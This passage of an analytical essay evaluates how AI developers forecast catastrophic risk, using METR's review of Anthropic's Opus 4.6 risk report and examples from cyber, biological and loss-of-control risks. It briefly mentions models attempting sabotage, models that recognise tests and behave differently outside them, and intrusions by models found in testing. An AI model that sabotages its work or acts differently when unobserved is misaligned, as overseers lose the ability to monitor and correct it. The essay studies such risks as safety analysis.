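| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research | Significant issues | Yes |
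| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| It would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If confidence in the model's limits falls, future reports must be more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

METR's most important objection was to the step from "cannot fully automate research" to "low risk". AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. Research would not be fully automated, but it could become much faster. Suppose a team spends 80 per cent of its time on experiments and 20 per cent deciding what to try. If AI made the experiments almost instant, the team would work about five times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, so the real gain would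 be smaller, but it could still be large enough to cause the harm Anthropic fears.

Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry support this objection. They define the dangerous ability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached that level, but its argument dealt almost entirely with full automation.

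METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true, but Anthropic had only assumed it. A company could support the assumption by comparing AI with human experts in each field, or by asking experts who had tried to automate their own work.

METR's other objections concerned the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which METR considered far too broad to support a rating of "very low". Its own randomised trials on software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical of people's guesses about what better tools could get out of a model they had barely used.

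The wording may also have influenced the answers. The title referred to "ASL 4", the next level in Anthropic's scale of safeguards, and the introduction told staff that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached it. The key question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff could easily tell which answer would be convenient for the company. METR thought that this framing, and following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, might make the model look less capable. It saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, but had read only summaries of them.

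METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was substantially automating a dangerous field. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic gave METR extra information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR counted as meaningful evidence of lower risk. When METR asked about the missing survey answer, Anthropic replied that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". That may explain the answer, but the answer still cannot be counted as a no. METR suggested a more accurate summary: one person did not answer directly, and after the follow-up the other 15 put the chance below 50 per cent.

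METR finished two versions of its review on 27 April. One covers the risk report as it then stood. The other assumes that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", as METR expected. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, so omitting the word slightly overstated the result. These changes removed one significant issue and one minor one. By a count of METR's list, four significant and three minor issues remained, including the neglect of acceleration.

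METR told readers to rely on the original version. This is the right choice for an audit because a later correction doesn't change how well Anthropic supported its claim in February. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted sensitive information, but did neither. METR hopes to allow only redactions in future.

### The completed rating sheet

The ratings below show how the February finding does on the twelve audit questions. "Not ratable" means that the available documents don't contain the answer or that the question doesn't apply.

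| Audit question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written, repeatable procedure? | Partly met | Anthropic named its tests and one cut-off, but gave no rule for getting from the results to "very low" |
| 2. Split into parts, with an estimate for each? | Not met | Anthropic listed three dangers but estimated neither their likelihood nor their size |
| 3. Separate forecasts combined by a fixed rule? | Partly met | Sixteen people answered a survey, but about a substitute question, and only some had to explain their answers |
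| 4. Reasons the forecast might be wrong? | Partly met | Anthropic admitted the weakness of its tests but overlooked acceleration without full automation |
| 5. Made or checked by people with nothing to gain? | Partly met | Anthropic's staff made the forecast; METR checked it after publication, subject to a veto |
| 6. Reference class and base rate? | Not met | The argument uses no set of comparable past cases |
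| 7. Choice of class justified? | Not ratable | There was no reference class to justify |
| 8. Probability or range, and period? | Not met | "Very low" has no number or period; the three months apply only to the survey |
| 9. Resolution criteria fixed in advance? | Not met | Anthropic did not define the catastrophe, and some staff misunderstood "replacement" |
| 10. Enough disclosure for an outside check? | Partly met | Anthropic published the results, including the unfavourable ones, but not the internal tests or survey questions |
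| 11. Earlier forecasts scored and shown to forecasters? | Not ratable | Anthropic compared this survey with earlier ones but did not say whether anyone had scored the answers |
| 12. Large errors reviewed? | Not ratable | This was Anthropic's first risk report on the subject, and it describes no earlier errors |

No question on the sheet is fully met, but a company that had published only the words "very low" would have received far more "not ratable" ratings. Question 7 is not ratable because a second "not met" would count the missing reference class twice. A full audit would need another rater, who might reasonably disagree about questions 1 and 5. For example, METR began its review only after Anthropic had published the forecast, so a strict rater could score question 5 as "not met".

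The failure on question 2 matters most because splitting the problem into parts would probably have exposed the gap METR found. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, someone would have had to list the ways research might speed up, and partial automation is an obvious one. The failures on questions 8 and 9 prevent anyone from scoring the forecast.

Question 6 may have been the easiest to fix. Staff told Anthropic that the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself. Going from 12-hour tasks to 40-hour ones takes about 1.7 doublings, or about seven months at the faster rate The Decoder reports and a year at the slower one. Both are longer than the survey's three months, so past trends support the staff's answer and would have been a useful independent check on it. The check would not have been conclusive, because handling a long software task with a clear goal is easier than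 deciding what to do for a week.

### A better survey

Anthropic could still ask its staff but change almost everything else about how it does so. The design below follows the IDEA procedure, in which experts answer privately, discuss their evidence and then answer again.

| | February survey | Redesigned survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16, chosen by Anthropic | 60, drawn at random from technical staff who have used the final model for at least ten hours |
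| Organiser | Anthropic | An outside facilitator |
| Title | Names the safeguard level at stake | "Survey of research abilities" |
| Answers | Broad categories, the lowest being "under 50%" | Lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimate, with any figure from 0 to 100% |
| Follow-up | Only with people whose answers implied more risk | Everyone discusses the anonymous answers in groups of about ten |
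| Missing answers | One counted as a no | Reported as missing |
| Result | Number of people who said yes | Median, spread and both rounds of answers |
| Afterwards | No scoring planned | The facilitator scores every answer on a fixed date |

Sixty people spending two hours each would use 120 hours of staff time, about three working weeks for one person. The August 2025 survey of 132 staff shows that a sample of 60 is practical.

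The questions also need outcomes that someone can check. The facilitator could ask staff for the probability of each of these:

1. **Replacement.** Within three months, the model completes at least 8 of 10 week-long research projects to the standard of an entry-level researcher. Reviewers who don't know whether a person or a model did the work decide whether it meets the standard.
2. **Acceleration.** Within a year, AI at least doubles the company's rate of progress, according to an outside assessor's central estimate.
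3. **A test score.** The next model scores above a stated figure on a saved set of research tasks.

The acceleration question addresses METR's main objection. The test score would give staff early feedback. The company would have to commit to running the ten projects even if it expected the model to fail, since otherwise nobody could score the replacement question.

Suppose the median answer to the acceleration question is 15 per cent. A separate panel that includes outsiders estimates that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent if progress doubles and 0.01 per cent if it doesn't. The total is:

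0.15 × 1% + 0.85 × 0.01% = about 0.16%

If the median had been 2 per cent, the total would have been about 0.03 per cent. The two results fall on opposite sides of the 0.1 per cent boundary in the five risk-rating bands suggested earlier, yet staff with either view would have ticked "unlikely" in a survey like February's. All these probabilities are invented, and the panel's 1 per cent would be very hard to estimate well, but the company would know which figure to debate.

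The company should also decide before the survey what it will do with the answers. For example, it might commit to a longer investigation if the median estimate of the chance of acceleration is above 10 per cent, or if a quarter of staff put the chance above 30 per cent. The second condition covers cases where a few people know something that a confident majority has missed.

Random sampling can't remove biases common to all employees, who may own stock in the company and may rely on the same internal impressions of the model. The facilitator could therefore put the same questions to a dozen outside researchers with access to the model and publish their answers separately.

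### A right answer from a weak argument

The February rating was very probably right about Opus 4.6, but a company that wrote "very low" for every model without testing any would have been right too. A sound method also has to detect the first model for which that rating is wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view soon after the release of Opus 4.6. In one part of his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, he was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release based on a staff survey after its rule-out tests stopped working, though he thought other companies' systems were worse. In the next part, he judged that the release was correct but the process was breaking down, and that Anthropic was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

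An auditor should record whether they agree with a conclusion separately from how well it is argued, as METR did. If METR had reported only that it agreed, Anthropic would have had little reason to improve the survey, and if it had reported only the faults, some readers would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

### What the August report changed

The August 2026 report raised the rating to "low", with less confidence, and changed the question from whether a model could replace a junior researcher, as in February, to whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. This change largely answers METR's objection about acceleration. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning of something much larger, a year in which AI improves as much as it would from a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale.

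The evidence had changed too. In February, Anthropic had described progress as relatively steady, but Axios later reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research. A new test called CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, and the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

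CoBench leaves more room for improvement than the saturated tests did, but an auditor should ask how Anthropic chose the cut-off of 85, as with the earlier cut-off of 0.6. Anthropic also left out problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reliably solve, so Model 2's score of 62.8 per cent understates the share of the original problems it could diagnose.

According to Mowshowitz, staff opinion had also shifted, and substantial numbers of engineers now thought Anthropic might be able to replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic also looked at fields other than AI research, which begins to fill the gap METR had found in the argument that treats AI research as an early sign. The evidence from those fields was thin, since the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10 per cent came from one interview.

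The August report still gave no probability of catastrophe, so it still does not satisfy question 8. Anthropic repeated that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. The omission matters more than it did in February because, as METR found, the models may already have crossed the early warning threshold.

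## Where forecasting practice works for new risks and where it fails

Anthropic could fix most of the faults in its February finding with a better survey and a published probability, but it still could not find out whether its probability of a catastrophe was right within any useful time. How much forecasting practice can help depends on how often the harm, or something close to it, has already happened.

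| Practices | Cyberattacks (frequent) | Biological attacks (rare, some history) | Loss of control of AI (no catastrophe yet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured methods | Work, and companies can check the results | Work, but checks take years | Work, but nobody can check the final estimate |
| Base rates | Work if forecasters update them often | Work for attempts and small attacks | Work only for parts of the problem, such as monitoring failures |
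| Recorded predictions | Work for the harm itself | Work for attempts and laboratory results | Work for test results and minor incidents |
| Feedback | Arrives within months | Arrives slowly, except from laboratory trials | Arrives only for the parts |

### Cyberattacks

FIRST, a non-profit association of computer security teams, forecasts the number of new software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) published each year. In February 2026 it gave a median of 59,427 for the year and a 90 per cent range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By 13 November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), which is far above the median but still inside the range. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports a Google figure of 10,740 for August. If that monthly pace continues,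 the year will end close to the upper limit.

The total has stayed within the range because FIRST learned from an earlier forecast. The 2025 total reached the top of FIRST's range on the last day of the year, according to Computer Weekly, and FIRST then switched to ranges that can extend further above the median than below it. A symmetrical range with the same median and lower limit would have had an upper limit of about 88,800, and the forecast would have failed by November. FIRST also published the error in its 2025 forecast, which SecurityBrief gives as 7.48 per cent for the annual total.

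An auditor should score the version of a forecast that the forecaster published. In June, FIRST's next revision raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 vulnerabilities because the count to the end of April was 46 per cent higher than projected (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). But Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, calculated the 46 per cent from a February baseline of 43,757 for the year, not from the published median of 59,427. Spread evenly over the year, the published median implies about 19,500 vulnerabilities by the end of April, and the actual count of about 20,300 was only 4 per cent higher.

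Sources disagree about how fast the number of exploited software flaws is growing. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent in a year. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, which makes the yearly pace about two-thirds higher. VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of published flaws, so the number exploited must have roughly doubled along with the number published. A company's forecast of a rise of at least 50 per cent would have been wrong by the first count and right by the other two, so its resolution criteria would have to name the source.

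AI changed how people find software flaws, so last year's base rate was not a good guide, even with plentiful data. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in flaws found to AI. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge to level off once AI has searched old code. A company that forecasts cyber risk should therefore update its base rates every few months.

### Biological attacks

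Base rates work for smaller biological attacks. The US has recorded about eight ricin incidents this century, which by a standard calculation is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about once every seven years to once every year and a half. This range is wide but useful, because it rules out both "almost never" and "every month".

The main weakness of forecasting practice for new risks is the lack of feedback. Suppose AI doubled the rate of ricin incidents, and three happened over the next five years. That count would be only about 1.5 times as likely at the doubled rate as at the old one, so after five years a company would have learned very little about whether AI had raised the rate. Predictions about laboratory trials resolve in months, so the company would learn faster from those.

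The baseline will also become harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers start using AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Companies may then have to rely on trials with recruited participants to estimate uplift. Records of past attacks, including plots that police stopped, are therefore worth collecting now.

### Loss of control

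Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, and there is a simple way to work out how much evidence of safety that record provides.

It is the same calculation that put an upper bound on the share of Anthropic's staff who might have said yes. When an event has not happened in n independent trials and n is large, the calculation simplifies to:

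Upper 95 per cent bound = 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new X-ray contrast agent. If none of 167 patients has a serious reaction, the risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8 per cent.

To show with this rule that a yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent, a company would need about 3,000 years without the event. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains that the rule assumes independent trials and a constant probability, so the years would also have to be comparable. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so even consecutive years are hardly comparable.

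About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If those years were comparable, the exact upper bound on the yearly risk would be 53 per cent (3/n is too rough for such small numbers). Counting days instead does not lower the bound, because about 1,460 days without an event put the daily risk below roughly 0.2 per cent, which adds up to the same 53 per cent over a year. Counting ten companies separately would give 40 company-years and a yearly bound of about 7 per cent for each company, but the companies use similar methods and could all be wrong about the same thing.

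Earlier knowledge can greatly lower the upper bound. In the X-ray example, doctors know that an older agent causes serious reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients. Winkler and colleagues start from that rate and assume a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 per cent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound is 0.11 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent without the earlier knowledge, so most of the reassurance comes from experience with the older agent. Future AI systems have no such predecessor, so if a company reports a very low probability of losing control, the auditor should ask what the company believed before it looked at the record, and why.

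Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can also make a real danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The 3/n rule put the test's false-alarm rate at up to 0.023 per cent. That figure gave a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder, while the paper's best estimate gave 5.3 per cent. She did have it. AI companies could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm. Staff who assume a high false-alarm rate to be on the safe side will be too quick to dismiss its first warning.

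Combining several such bounds also produces a figure that is more pessimistic than the 5 per cent level suggests, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. A company should therefore combine full ranges instead.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose a company forecasts a 20 per cent chance that criminals will use its new model to shut down a hospital within a year. It adds safeguards that cut the chance to 2 per cent, and no such attack happens. The forecast looks alarmist, although it may have been right about the model without safeguards. If the company scores its staff's forecasts without accounting for the safeguards, it will teach them to stop giving warnings.

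The company can avoid this by recording two forecasts, one for release with the safeguards and one for release without them, then scoring the first and marking the second void. This is fair to the forecasters, but nobody learns whether the warning was right. For minor harms such as spam, the company could turn on a filter for a random half of accounts and score both forecasts, but it would be unethical to run the same experiment with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons.

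Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Similarly, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can attract investment that makes it arrive sooner.

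### Secrecy and long-range forecasts

Companies have good reasons to keep some forecasts secret, since a detailed account of how an attack might succeed could help an attacker. But outsiders can't score secret forecasts. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues favoured publishing the general findings and sharing the details with a few trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it. One model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because aviation companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to regulators.

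A trusted body could publish scores without revealing the questions, for example "forecast 7: 10 per cent, did not happen". It would need the full list of forecasts from the start, because otherwise the company could unseal only the successful ones.

Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster who predicts next year's test scores well may be poor at long-range forecasts, such as when AI will match people at most work. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and researchers directed and checked it.) Tetlock's 25-year study, which found some long-range skill, is only a partial exception. A company that relies on a panel's good record should state the time horizon of the scored questions.

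### Dangers that nobody has listed

The car-repair experiment showed that people underestimate causes missing from a list. Nobody can write a complete list for AI, so experts at the workshop thought that many current risk models give only a lower bound. That is enough to compare two safeguards, but it can't show that the total risk is below a limit. If a company's eight listed routes to catastrophe add up to 0.05 per cent and its limit is 0.1 per cent, the company still has to argue that all the unlisted routes add up to less than 0.05 per cent.

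In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. They propose a method that tries to move events from the third group to the second. It builds on an existing US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

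For AI, the procedure has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also watch for real events and update their estimates.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total risk.
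5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

Suppose the underwriters expect one event every 200 years, with losses of $50 billion. The expected loss is $250 million a year. Analysts who don't write scenarios might have only a 20 per cent chance of thinking of this event, so on average their estimates would leave out $200 million of that annual loss.

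Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters separate because a vivid story can make an event seem likely. Underwriters who did not help write the story can more easily conclude that the event is close to impossible. The method could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

The proposal is a mathematical model that nobody has yet tried on AI. It assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, so it cannot show that their estimates would be accurate. The insurance precedent supports only half of the method, because the programme mainly collects estimates of losses, not probabilities. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday is practically zero, so the underwriters have to estimate the chance of a class of similar attacks. If two scenarios belong to the same class, adding their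 risks counts the same danger twice.

Carpenter and colleagues admit several other limits. Attacks tend to cluster, but their model treats them as independent. Writers may keep inventing variations on familiar disasters. Criminals could learn from the published stories, and a misaligned AI system could avoid the actions people had prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, which would bring back the problem of secrecy.

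A company could test the method on smaller incidents first. If underwriters gave each of 100 separate cyber scenarios a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, about one should happen per year on average. After several years, the company would know whether the underwriters were roughly calibrated and how many real incidents had matched none of the scenarios.

### Other substitutes for a track record

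Forecasting the intermediate steps is the most practical substitute, and the prediction log described earlier records such forecasts. But a good record on some steps does not reduce the uncertainty about others. Suppose a company has shown that its monitors miss 10 per cent of planted sabotage attempts, but the yearly chance that a model makes a serious attempt could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 per cent. The yearly chance of an undetected attempt could then be anywhere from 0.001 to 1 per cent. The company can run thousands of monitoring tests, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them.

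Conditional forecasts help officials make decisions. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who know an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still do not know whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking, for example, how the forecast would change under different investments or treaties. But nobody can score a forecast whose condition is never met, and forecasters may not stand by their answers when it is met. After AI matched expert virologists, a new panel's risk estimate was not as high as the earlier panel's conditional forecasts implied.

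Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they can reveal a trend. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from them, a company would need to know what share of near misses turn into one. Anthropic found four intrusions by its models, and the UK's AI Security Institute found incidents in nine test runs. None of the 13 became a catastrophe. Even if they were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of such incidents that become catastrophes would be about 21 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring. Jackson and colleagues also note that organisations document AI near misses poorly. A rising count may therefore mean only that people have started looking for them.

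A company that uses a safety margin acts well before the danger point, so it doesn't need a precise forecast, but it still has to decide how wide the margin should be. Suppose it picks a margin larger than the jump in test scores for any of its last five models. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the chance that the next jump exceeds the margin could be as high as 45 per cent. Anthropic had this difficulty with its sixfold buffer. A margin is still better than none, and the company can widen it whenever a jump comes close to it.

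### Whether untested forecasts should influence policy

Armstrong and his fellow auditors thought that decision makers should disregard the polar bear forecasts because the methods behind them were unscientific. By the same reasoning, decision makers would give forecasts of AI catastrophe no weight until someone had validated the methods. There are good reasons for this position. Without a track record, officials can't tell a careful forecaster from a careless one, and they may listen to whoever tells the most frightening story. Precaution can also harm people, if a government delays a model that would have helped researchers find new drugs.

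Others see deep uncertainty as a reason to prepare. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with a war over Taiwan or another attack like the one on 11 September 2001, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on the probability. Jackson and colleagues add that validating a risk model may require the events it is meant to help prevent, so officials who wait for a validated forecast may not get one until after a catastrophe.

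The two sides disagree mainly about what officials should assume when they set a forecast aside. Officials who ignore a forecast usually act as though the risk is negligible, which is also an untested forecast. Armstrong's "no trend" forecast for polar bears was untested too.

The more it costs to act on a forecast, the better the forecast needs to be. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss, it pays for itself when that chance is above 0.02 per cent. To reject the safeguard based only on the historical record, a company would need about 15,000 years without such a loss. Withholding the model might cost $50 billion. Even if that removed the risk completely, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of the loss were above 50 per cent. A very rough forecast can therefore justify the safeguard, but withholding the model requires much stronger evidence.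 Loss of life and irreversible harm lower both thresholds, but a frightening scenario is not enough by itself to justify action. Carpenter and colleagues warn against choosing the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

### What to conclude from a failed audit

Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and companies base their safety claims on poor forecasts for 80 per cent of models, whether or not the model is dangerous. Of the 80 models whose forecasts fail an audit, 4 are dangerous. That is still 5 per cent, so a failed audit does not change the probability that a model is dangerous. If companies with dangerous models were more careless, and 90 per cent of their forecasts failed, the figure would rise only to 5.6 per cent.

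A reader who put the risk at about 5 per cent might have lowered that estimate to 1 per cent after trusting the company's report. After the failed audit, the reader should return to about 5 per cent, because the failure removes a reason for reassurance but isn't evidence of danger. If that risk is too high for release, the company needs better safeguards or better evidence about the model. If it is acceptable, the company can release the model but can't give the failed forecast as its reason.
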